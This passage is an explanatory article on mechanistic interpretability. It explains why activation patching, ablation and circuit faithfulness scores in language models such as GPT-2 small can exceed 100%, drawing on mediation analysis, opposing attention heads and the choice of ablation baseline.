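# Interpretability interventions that recover more than 100% of a model's behaviour

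## What does "fraction of performance recovered" measure?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a neural network turns its input into its output by studying the numbers inside it. Its standard experiment is an intervention, in which researchers run a language model, change part of its internal activity and measure how the output changes. They often report the result as a fraction of the model's normal performance. For example, restoring one component might recover 60% of that performance, or a small set of components might recover 90% on its own.

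Some of these fractions exceed 100%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) discuss an experiment in which copying one learned direction of a model's internal state scored 109.8%, while copying the whole state, including that direction, scored exactly 100%. They note that researchers usually treat a larger change in the output as stronger evidence. By that standard, the single direction would explain the model better than the whole state does. A share cannot be larger than the whole, so the percentage must measure something else.

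### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for coming next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the model's top guess.

A language model turns text into logits through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which is a running sum. Each layer computes something from the current total and adds the result to it. Attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, do part of this computation by moving information from one token position to another. Blocks of neurons called MLPs do the rest, processing each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the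 residual stream at the final position into logits.

Many of the experiments use a single toy task, indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The model is given a sentence with two names, one of which is repeated, and has to finish it with the other name. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda) uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right next word is "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which is positive when the model favours "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56 on such sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one.

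The task also has a natural corrupted version, which Nanda makes by changing one word. The second half of the sentence becomes "Mary gave the bag to", so the right answer becomes "John". Both prompts still contain two names, a shop and a gift. They differ only in which name repeats, so any difference between the two runs must come from that.

### Patching in two directions

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) breaks it into three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the researchers save its internal states. In the corrupted run, it processes the altered sentence. In the patched run, it processes the altered sentence again, but the researchers overwrite one state with its value from the clean run and recompute everything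 after it. If the logit difference moves back towards Mary, that state carried information about which name repeats.

Researchers then patch the model's internal states one at a time. When Nanda did this for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, patching in the early layers had an effect at the position of the repeated name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. This method shows where the information is, but not what the model computes with it. It also cannot show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because that is true of both prompts.

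Denoising restores clean values in a corrupted run, while noising puts corrupted values into a clean run. The practitioners' guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it.

Denoising and noising can give different results for the same component. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only when both A and B send it the right signal. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, denoising A restores the answer, but noising A leaves it intact because B still sends the right signal. So a report that a component recovers nothing may be accurate for one method but badly misleading about the other.

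### Ablation, circuits and steering

Where patching swaps in information from another sentence, ablation tries to remove a component's information. The difficulty is that the later layers expect some input, so researchers have to put something in its place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, review the options. For an attention head that copies a name to the output, they work out as follows:

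- Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the fact that the head outputs a name and removes which name.
- Resample ablation uses the head's output on another sentence, drawn at random.
- Noise ablation adds random noise to the normal value, which may leave some of the information in place.
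- Counterfactual ablation uses the head's output on a matched sentence, such as the corrupted prompt above. This is noising under another name.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant does the least damage, and researchers find that constant by training.

Ablation methods are not interchangeable. Li and Janson point out that replacing a component's output can hurt the model both by deleting information and by "spoofing", which means feeding later layers a signal that means something else or never occurs in normal use. On IOI, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They attribute most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation to the replacement value.

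A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers think carries out a task. To test one, they ablate everything outside it and check whether the circuit still performs the task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. Some heads detect that a name has appeared before, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output. With the other heads ablated, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. Researchers call this kind of agreement between circuit and model faithfulness.

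Steering adds something to the model instead of restoring or removing it. Researchers add a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the residual stream to push the model towards some behaviour. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a simple method for finding such a vector, using the example of backtracking, which is when a model abandons a line of reasoning and goes back. The researchers collect a model's written reasoning and mark the places where it backtracks. They then average the internal states around those places and subtract the average over all the reasoning to get the steering vector for backtracking.

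### The formula and its two fixed points

All of these experiments can feed the same formula:

Recovery score = (score after the intervention − floor) / (reference − floor)

The floor is the score that counts as 0%, and the reference is the score that counts as 100%. In a denoising experiment on IOI, the floor is the logit difference in the corrupted run and the reference is the logit difference in the clean run. In an invented example, the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 5.5 after patching. The clean and corrupted runs differ by 4 − (−2) = 6, and patching raises the corrupted run's logit difference by 5.5 − (−2) = 7.5. The recovery score is therefore 7.5 / 6 = 1.25, or 125%.

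The odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of "Mary" in the clean run, about 7 to 1 in favour of "John" in the corrupted run, and about 245 to 1 in favour of "Mary" in the patched run. The patch more than undid the corruption, since it left the odds of "Mary" higher than they were in the clean run.

The denominator in this example, 6, is called the total effect. It is the change in the output when the whole input switches from one sentence to the other, and Tanyel and Ayvaz use it as their unit of measurement. A score of 125% then means that changing one internal state moved the output 1.25 times as much as replacing the entire sentence did.

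Noising can overshoot too, but the overshoot may appear as a negative percentage instead of one above 100%. If corrupting one state takes the clean run from 4 to −3, the formula gives (−3 + 2) / 6, or about −17%. A study that measures the share of performance destroyed would report the same result as 117%.

The formula does not limit the score to values between 0 and 1. Those numbers are reference points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale, and a score can fall outside them. Zhang and Nanda write only that their normalised logit difference "typically lies in [0,1]". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits found on one variant of a task against the data of other variants. Of its 817 faithfulness values, 125 fall below 0 or above 1, and the full range is −0.85 to 2.49.

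Circuit studies use the same formula but define its terms differently. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the model with every component mean-ablated as the floor and the intact model as the reference. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does much the same with a choice of ablations. Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% more simply, by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. This amounts to a floor of zero, where the model has no preference between the two names. *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing hypotheses about what a model computes, uses the model's loss (its average prediction error), and its floor is the loss after shuffling which answer belongs to which output.

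In steering studies, the reference is often a different model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models with "thinking" models, which are the same models trained further to reason at length before answering. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the hybrid adds a steering vector selected based on the thinking model's internal state. The floor is the base model's accuracy and the reference is the thinking model's. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) evaluates trained steering vectors by how much of the gain from full fine-tuning they recover.

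| Experiment | Floor (0%) | Reference (100%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Corrupted run | Clean run | Zhang and Nanda |
| Circuit, simple ratio | Logit difference of zero | Intact model | Wang and colleagues |
| Circuit, normalised | Model with everything ablated | Intact model | Mueller and colleagues |
| Hypothesis test on loss | Loss with shuffled answers | Loss of the intact model | *Causal scrubbing* |
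| Steering towards another model | Base model | Thinking model | Venhoff and colleagues |
| Trained steering vector | Model before fine-tuning | Fully fine-tuned model | *Small Vectors, Big Effects* |

Recoveries of 90% in different rows of this table measure largely different things. Within each row, 100% is a reference level that scores can exceed, and how far they can exceed it varies greatly.

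The same recovery percentage can correspond to very different accuracies, as the results of Venhoff and colleagues on 1,000 competition-style maths questions show. In their smallest pair of models, the base model scored 28.8% and the thinking model 38.5%, while the hybrid scored 39.2%, a recovery of 107.4%. The hybrid beat the thinking model by only 0.7 points, and the thinking model's score has a spread of 0.5. A system that answered every question correctly would have a recovery of about 734%. For a much larger pair, with a base model at 65.7% and a thinking model at 97.5%, a perfect score would be a recovery of only about 108%, so a hybrid would have to answer almost every question correctly to reach the 107.4% that the smallest pair's hybrid reached with 39%.

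### Three claims behind one percentage

"The circuit recovers 100% of performance" could mean at least three things: that the intervention returns the output to its reference level, that the model relies on this circuit for the behaviour when nobody intervenes, or that the altered model performs the task well. The formula measures only the first, and only for the output that the researchers chose to score. The other two claims need more evidence.

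An intervention can fully restore a behaviour while involving only some of the components that produce it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the invented example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in an early layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer completely. In a normal run, however, the neuron depends on the head's output, so treating full recovery as a full explanation would leave out the head.

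When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads copied the name instead. A simpler circuit without these backup heads came about as close to the model's performance as their full circuit did, but it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. When they removed further heads from both that circuit and the model, the model kept much more of its performance. They therefore ask for completeness as well as faithfulness, where completeness means that the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes a version of completeness in its scoring. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and ablating it should leave the model performing no better than ablating everything.

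A circuit can score higher on recovery than another and still reproduce the model's behaviour less well. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. It scored each circuit on how close its output probabilities came to the intact model's, then checked on fresh prompts how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, usually by counting how often it gave the model's own answer. Among circuits found by four automated methods, the higher-scoring circuit reproduced the behaviour less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

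Some disagreement is expected, since a small shift in probability can change an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged. But on an acronym-completion task, with zero ablation and circuits the researchers made by swapping components in and out of a published one, the wrongly preferred circuit matched the model's answers about 25 percentage points less often on average. Geng and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the ablation itself, which changes the inputs to the remaining components. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 selected reversals disappeared. So a circuit may score highly partly because it still works well when ablation changes its inputs.

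The usual description of this metric, as the proportion of the model's performance that the circuit "explains", is misleading because scores can exceed 100%. *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes its formula this way, and *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) follows it in studying garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation. Its circuit for one type of sentence scored 0.20, which reads naturally as a fifth of the behaviour. But its circuit for another type scored 3.48, and a circuit cannot explain 348% of a behaviour. *Causal scrubbing* is more careful, stating that its percentage "can exceed 100% or be negative" and is "not very meaningful as a fraction", though values closer to 100% do indicate a hypothesis more consistent with the model.

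The reference model may not perform the task well itself. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of the paper's IOI prompts right. Wang and colleagues report 99.3% for the same model, but they only checked which of the two names it ranked higher. Mueller and colleagues, who let the models generate freely, found 92% for GPT-2 small and only 71% for Llama-3.1 8B, a far larger model. A circuit that captured Llama's behaviour perfectly should get the same 29% of prompts wrong.

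*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore compares the circuit's answer with the model's own answer instead of the correct one, and counts agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. A model can also perform well when recovery is low. In Venhoff and colleagues' large pair, the hybrid recovered only 12.5% of the distance to the thinking model but answered 69.7% of the questions correctly, far more than the small hybrid, which recovered 107.4%.

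The invented 125% from the IOI example means something different under each claim. As a measure of restoration, it means the behaviour was more than fully restored. As a measure of performance, it means the circuit gives the correct answer a wider margin than the clean run, which already had it right. As a measure of explanation, it means the circuit is as far from the model's behaviour as one that scores 75%. Mueller and colleagues concluded that "faithfulness" had been used for two different things and split it into two scores, each taken over a range of circuit sizes. The first adds up the recovery itself, so an overshoot improves it, while the second adds up the distance from 100% in either direction, so an overshoot counts as error.

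## Why can part of a model beat the whole model?

Part of a model can score higher than the whole because other parts lower the score. Suppose two paths lead from the input to the output. One adds 5 to the logit difference and the other subtracts 1, so together they add 4. Restoring only the helpful path raises the logit difference by 5, which gives a recovery score of 5 / 4, or 125%. Restoring only the opposing path gives −1 / 4, or −25%. The two scores add up to 100%, and the 125% is not an experimental error.

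How far the score exceeds 100% depends on how much of the helpful path's effect the opposing path cancels. If the opposing path took away 4, the helpful path would still add 5, but its score would be 5 / 1, or 500%. If the opposing path took away 5, the total would be zero and the score would be undefined, even though the helpful path would be just as strong.

This kind of cancellation can easily happen in language models, since one head can push the residual stream towards "Mary" and a later head can push it towards "John". Even patching the whole state at a single site can recover more than 100% of the behaviour if the opposing push comes from somewhere else.

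### Proportions above 100% in statistics

Statisticians have known about a version of this problem since at least the 1970s. It comes up in mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. That part is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. *Mediation Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2016) gives the usual summary, the "proportion mediated", which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Activation patching fits this description closely. The treatment is the switch from one sentence to another, the mediator is the patched component, and the outcome is the logit difference.

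The proportion mediated falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. MacKinnon, Fairchild and Fritz (2007), in an earlier review also titled *Mediation Analysis*, call this inconsistent mediation and illustrate it with a hypothetical factory. More intelligent workers make more widgets, but they also get bored more easily, and boredom makes them produce less. If the two effects cancel exactly, intelligence seems unrelated to output even though both effects are real. As an example with invented numbers, suppose intelligence directly adds 5 widgets an hour and the resulting boredom removes 1. The total effect is 4 widgets an hour, so boredom mediates −25% of it and the direct effect makes up 125%.

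An older, very popular test for mediation required researchers to find a significant total effect before looking for a mediator. Valeri and VanderWeele (2013), in *Mediation analysis allowing for exposure-mediator interactions and causal interpretation*, report that statisticians now agree this is unnecessary, because opposing effects can offset each other in the total.

Most of the advice on the ratio itself is to distrust it:

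- MacKinnon and colleagues warn that it is unstable in samples smaller than about 500. For cases with opposite signs, they pass on a suggestion by Alwin and Hauser to take absolute values first.
- Valeri and VanderWeele left it out of their software, citing a warning that it is unstable, especially when the treatment and the outcome are only weakly related.
- *manymome*, a more recent software package, checks the signs of all the effects and calculates the proportion only if they agree.

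Sample size is less of a concern for patching, since researchers can generate thousands of test sentences, but the problem with signs matters just as much because 125% can't be a share, however much data they have. Taking absolute values would give the helpful path in the opening example a share of 5 / (5 + 1), or 83%. However, this is its share of the combined size of the effects in both directions, not how much of the behaviour it restores.

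In studies of people, a direct effect larger than the total effect can also be a mistake. VanderWeele describes a trial in which therapy reduced depressive symptoms, and people who received it were also more likely to be taking antidepressants. A simple analysis suggested that the antidepressants made depression worse, which made the therapy's direct effect look larger than its total effect. But the people taking antidepressants were almost certainly in more difficult circumstances to begin with. Patching avoids this error because researchers set the component's value themselves. An overshoot in a patching experiment is therefore a real effect of the intervention, though it still needs an explanation.

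### When the parts do not simply add up

So far each path has had a fixed effect, but one part's effect often depends on what another part is doing. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* uses an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither works against the disease without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, and all of the drug's effect comes from the interaction.

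*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to activation patching. A component can have its clean or corrupted value, and so can the rest of the model, which makes four possible runs. The table shows these runs with the invented numbers from the earlier IOI example, in which denoising a state scored 125% and noising one destroyed 117% of the performance. Here both results come from patching the same component.

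| Logit difference | Everything else corrupted | Everything else clean |
|---|---|---|
| Component corrupted | −2 (corrupted run) | −3 (noising) |
| Component clean | 5.5 (denoising) | 4 (clean run) |

Three quantities follow from these four numbers:

- The pure indirect effect is the denoising result minus the corrupted run, 5.5 − (−2) = 7.5. It is what the component adds when everything else is corrupted.
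- The pure direct effect is the noising result minus the corrupted run, −3 − (−2) = −1. It is what everything else adds when the component is corrupted.
- The interaction is clean − denoising − noising + corrupted, or 4 − 5.5 + 3 − 2 = −0.5. It is the part of the total that neither effect accounts for alone.

When the three are added together, the denoising and noising results cancel and only the clean run minus the corrupted run remains:

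Total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

6 = 7.5 − 1 − 0.5

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, 7.5. Noising measures how far the clean run falls when the component is corrupted, 4 − (−3) = 7, which is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. The two results therefore agree only when the interaction is zero. The term "natural indirect effect" can be confusing because Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for the noising result but note that Pearl originally used it for the quantity that denoising measures.

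The equation also shows when each method overshoots, assuming the total effect is positive. Noising destroys more than 100% of the performance whenever the pure direct effect is negative, meaning that everything else pushes towards the wrong answer once the component is corrupted. Denoising recovers more than 100% whenever the pure direct effect and the interaction have a negative sum.

The second condition can hold even if the rest of the model doesn't oppose the answer by itself. Suppose the noising result in the table were 1 instead of −3. Denoising would still score 125%, but the pure direct effect would be +3 and the interaction −4.5. Everything else would raise the logit difference by 3 when the component was corrupted and lower it by 1.5 when the component was clean. Noising would destroy only 50% of the performance. So a denoising score of 125% fits two quite different models, and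 researchers need the noising run to tell them apart.

The same equation covers the earlier cases in which a component needs signals from both A and B, or from either one. If it needs both, the interaction accounts for the whole effect. If either is enough, A and B each recover 100% alone, and an interaction of −100% brings the total from 200% back to 100%.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove what makes the interaction large. For a component M and the information that bypasses it, B, their result is:

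Interaction = δM · H · δB

Here δM is how much the component's output changes between the two inputs, δB is how much the information bypassing the component changes, and H is the average curvature of the later computation, meaning how far its response departs from a straight line. If the later layers only added their inputs, H and the interaction would both be zero. If the two inputs are nearly identical, δM and δB are small, and the interaction usually is too.

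Their measurements on GPT-2 small fit this. They ranked all the attention heads by noising and by denoising, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. On IOI, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names. It dropped to 0.51 when the corrupted sentence used three unrelated names, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15. Real models also seem harder in this respect than some of the artificial ones researchers use to check their methods. In 99 of 129 small models compiled from simple programs, the interaction was essentially zero everywhere.

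### Heads that push towards the wrong name

GPT-2 small has components that oppose the right answer, and Wang and colleagues found some of them when they described the IOI circuit. The circuit has 26 heads, including name movers, which copy the right name, and two negative name movers, which push the output towards the wrong name.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head in both directions on 1,000 pairs of sentences, using three unrelated names in the corrupted version. The table shows five of the heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

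| Head | Type | Gain when restored to a corrupted run | Loss when removed from a clean run | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | −0.828 | 0.021 |

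A negative loss means that removing the head raises the logit difference. Removing L10H7 raises it by about 1.25. Wang and colleagues' average logit difference for the intact model was 3.56, so a "circuit" made of the other 143 heads would reach roughly 4.81, or 135% under their simple ratio. It would beat the full set of 144 heads because L10H7 lowers the logit difference. The exact number is only a rough guide, since it combines figures from two studies, but it shows the opening example in a real model.

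The name mover L9H6 is a stranger case, because restoring it to a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 1.09, but removing it from a clean run also raises the logit difference, by 0.47. A circuit that left it out would overshoot, which could mislead a researcher into thinking that L9H6 promotes the wrong name. A possible explanation is that the negative name movers in later layers respond to what the name movers write, so removing L9H6 also reduces how much they lower the logit difference. The behaviour of L10H7 supports this explanation, since it stops hurting the answer and helps it slightly once all three name movers are gone.

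L9H9 has the largest gain of any head when restored but ranks only 12th when removed. L8H6 ranks first when removed but 133rd when restored. The corrupted sentence probably explains much of this difference. L9H9 writes the right name directly, so its clean output is useful even in a corrupted run. L8H6 only keeps later heads from attending to certain positions, and the corrupted sentence no longer contains the right name for those heads to attend to.

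Training rewards a language model for accurate probabilities across all kinds of text, and a larger logit difference on IOI sentences doesn't always make those probabilities more accurate. Training could therefore produce heads that oppose the right answer on IOI sentences, because a head that lowers the probability of an obvious guess could improve predictions on text where that guess is wrong. Removing components sometimes raises accuracy as well as the logit difference, but a larger logit difference alone doesn't show that accuracy improved.

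### Backup heads and self-repair

Removing a component also changes what the later components do, because they receive different input. Researchers call this response self-repair when it makes up for part of the loss. The 5% loss that Wang and colleagues saw without the name movers is an example.

Self-repair hides part of the effect of removing a single component. In an invented example, a main head contributes 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head contributes nothing unless the main head is removed, in which case it adds 2.5. Removing only the main head lowers the logit difference by 0.5, and removing only the backup doesn't change it. Removing both lowers it by 3, six times the sum of the separate effects. If a study used that sum as its 100%, the pair would score 600%, even though neither head opposes the answer.

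Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this with what they call the cross-interaction:

Cost of removing A and B together = cost of removing A + cost of removing B + cross-interaction

A positive cross-interaction means that each part matters more once the other is gone, as with the backup head above. Removing L10H2, one of the eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups, weakens the answer by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers have been removed, so the cross-interaction is 0.26. Another of the eight, L11H2, weakens the answer by 0.36 in the intact model but strengthens it by 0.24 without the name movers.

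The largest change, however, comes from a negative name mover, L10H7, which goes from hurting the answer by 1.25 to helping it by 0.27, a swing of 1.52. Much of the apparent repair may therefore come from this head no longer hurting the answer, and less from backup heads contributing more.

Several of the labelled backups hardly act as backups. Wang and colleagues picked the eight using a threshold they called arbitrary, and found that four of them behave like name movers. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' tests, three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. The backups also don't explain why removing L9H9 has so little effect. When L9H9 alone is missing, the changes in the eight heads' effects add up to only about 0.3. Adding that to the 0.29 effect of removing L9H9 gives about 0.6, far below the 2.58 that L9H9 contributes when restored.

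The separate effects of removing two heads can also add up to more than the effect of removing both. The heads that detect the repeated name pass their results to heads such as L8H6, so removing a head from either group disrupts the same pathway and leaves less for the second removal to disrupt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs between these two groups, and all of them had a negative cross-interaction. For example, removing L8H6 lowers the score by 1.21, and removing L5H5, one of the detecting heads, lowers it by 1.08. Removing both lowers it by about 1.79, where simple addition would predict 2.30.

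Across the whole circuit, this double counting outweighs self-repair. Removing the 26 heads one at a time causes performance drops that add up to about 5.66, but removing all 26 at once causes a drop of 4.75. A study that credited each head with the drop from removing it alone would therefore explain 119% of what the circuit does, even after subtracting the effects of heads that hurt performance.

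### Removing the circuit costs more than removing everything

Even more oddly, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by less (3.68) than ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit (4.75). The gap is much larger than the statistical uncertainty of about 0.15 on each figure. Ablating all the heads did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the gap doesn't come from a few unusual sentences. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that Shi and colleagues saw something similar in 2024 when they knocked out connections instead of heads.

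If ablating every head counts as destroying 100% of the performance, then ablating only the circuit destroys 129%. The other 118 heads account for the excess. Ablating only those heads lowers performance by 1.44, and ablating only the circuit lowers it by 4.75. If the two effects were additive, ablating every head would lower it by 6.19. The actual drop is 3.68, and the difference is a cross-interaction of −2.52, apart from rounding.

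The 118 heads help when the circuit is working and hurt when it isn't, so it makes little sense to ask whether they support the answer without saying which case is meant. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is in place, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone, because they had been pushing the output towards the wrong name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention a similar reversal in medicine, where alcohol appeared to promote infection with a stomach bacterium in younger people and prevent it in older ones.

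The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers remove it or keep it. Removing its 26 heads destroys 129% of the effect. Keeping only those heads intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44 out of a possible 3.68, so the circuit recovers about 61%. Wang and colleagues reported 87%, but they used a different ablation method, so their figure isn't directly comparable with either. More than a third of the effect disappears without the heads outside the circuit, which someone who saw only the 129% could easily miss.

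### An overshoot as a missing part

An overshoot caused by opposing parts can reflect something true about the model. L10H7 lowers the margin for the right name, so an experiment that leaves it out should score above 100%. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that medical researchers too often treat interaction as a nuisance when it can be clinically useful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of interaction in language models. In the IOI circuit, the sign and size of the interaction roughly separate the name movers from the heads that depend on others, which a single patching score would not do.

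The same overshoot counts against the circuit as an explanation. If the intact model reaches 4 by adding 5 and subtracting 1, an explanation that includes only the 5 predicts the wrong output. It also leaves out why the model's output is below 5, and its error is larger on sentences where the opposing path is stronger. A complete explanation has to include the parts that lower the model's confidence in its answer.

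Wang and colleagues included the negative name movers, but an automated search could easily miss them. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads from most helpful to most harmful, L11H10 and L10H7 came 143rd and 144th out of 144 by either method. A search that kept the 26 most helpful heads would drop both and would probably get a higher recovery score. If the search instead ranked heads by how much removing them changed the result, ignoring the sign, L10H7 would come first.

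Restoring the missing heads to the circuit is a sensible check. If the score falls back towards 100%, the excess came from leaving them out, though L9H6 shows that not every such head is a source of the wrong answer. The check should also look at individual sentences. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) points out that Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A circuit that recovers 150% on half the sentences and 50% on the other half would average 100% if both halves had the same total effect. Large differences between sentences are common in this task. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the gain from restoring the head was larger than the average gain.

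## How do the baseline and the arithmetic change the percentage?

An overshoot can reflect something real about the model, such as heads that oppose the right answer, but its size also depends on how researchers calculate the score. The floor has the simplest effect. Subtracting 1 from the recovery score gives:

Recovery score − 1 = (score after the intervention − reference) / (reference − floor)

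The numerator is the gap between the altered model and the reference. The floor appears only in the denominator, so changing it rescales every gap while the outputs stay the same.

Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 3.0, and two circuits reach 3.3 and 2.7. The table shows each circuit's recovery score with three different baselines.

| Floor | Circuit at 3.3 | Circuit at 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
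| −3 | 105% | 95% |
| 0 | 110% | 90% |
| 2 | 130% | 70% |

All three floors could occur on IOI. If the corrupted sentence swaps the two names, the model should favour the wrong name about as strongly as it favoured the right one, so the floor is near −3. If the corrupted sentence uses three unrelated names, the model should have no preference between the original two, so the floor is near 0. A weak corruption, such as a little noise, might leave the floor at 2.

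As long as the floor is below the reference, changing it can't move a score from one side of 100% to the other, but it can change how far the score is from 100%. A very damaging floor pulls every score towards 100%, so a circuit with a higher percentage may be worse than one scored against a less damaging floor. If the intact model's logit difference is 3, a score of 95% with a floor of −3 means a logit difference of 2.7, while a score of 80% with a floor of 2 means 2.8, which is closer to the intact model.

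The floor can also affect which circuit researchers select. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* says researchers usually keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. In the example above, a circuit reaches 80% at 1.8 with a floor of −3, but at 2.8 with a floor of 2, so the lower floor would probably let a smaller circuit pass.

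### What each ablation leaves in the floor

In circuit studies, the floor is usually the score of the model with every component ablated, so it depends on what the ablation removes.

| Ablation | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including what all the prompts share | Nothing, though the zeros themselves may disrupt later layers |
| Mean | What varies between prompts | What the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next |
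| Resample | What is specific to the current prompt | What the prompts share, plus details of a different prompt |
| Noise | Part of the signal, depending on the strength of the noise | The rest of the signal |
| Optimal | What is specific to the current prompt | The constants that do the least damage |

Li and Janson call an ablation "total" if the replacement value doesn't depend on the current prompt. Noise is the only method in the table that isn't total, so a baseline made with noise can fall almost anywhere between the intact model and a badly damaged one.

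Two ablations that both remove the right answer can still give different floors. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested a model on recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced its accuracy to about 33%, the level of random guessing. Resample ablation reduced it to 0%, because the replacement values came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and made the model name that sport. If an intact model scored 90% and a circuit scored 60%, the circuit's recovery would be 47% with the 33% floor and 67% with the 0% floor.

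In practice the circuit's score would change too, because researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit the same way they ablate the whole model to get the floor. In the sports example, the circuit also fell to 0% under resample ablation. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that mean ablation tended to give higher faithfulness than zero ablation on two of its three tasks, with little difference on IOI. If only the floor had changed, a milder one would have lowered any score that was already below 100%, so where such scores rose, the circuits must have worked better with mean ablation than with zero ablation.

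Li and Janson prove that no total ablation does less damage than optimal ablation, where damage means the loss measured against the intact model's own predictions. If the replacement value is drawn at random, the average damage can't be lower than the damage from the best single constant. Optimal ablation removes just as much information about the prompt as zero, mean or resample ablation, so any extra damage from those methods must come from misleading signals.

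On IOI, optimal ablation of the median component did 17.7% as much damage as resample ablation. It also ranked components in nearly the same order as counterfactual ablation, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. On this measure of damage, optimal ablation puts the floor as close to the reference as a total ablation can, so it magnifies shortfalls and overshoots the most. Its main drawback is that the best constants depend on the circuit, so researchers have to train them again for each one. Li and Janson consider this impractical for search methods that test a separate circuit at every step.

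Comparisons between methods can hold under a different type of ablation even if the percentages change. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses mean ablation for its main results and repeats one set of experiments with zero ablation. With both, circuits built from individual neurons needed the fewest parts, and the same method for choosing them did best.

### "Loss recovered" and its floor

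The choice of floor has caused the most argument in work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The rewritten state is only an approximation, so researchers put it into the model in place of the original and measure how much the model's predictions suffer. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a common score for this, called loss recovered, which is equivalent to:

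Loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the approximation) / (loss with zeros − loss of the intact model)

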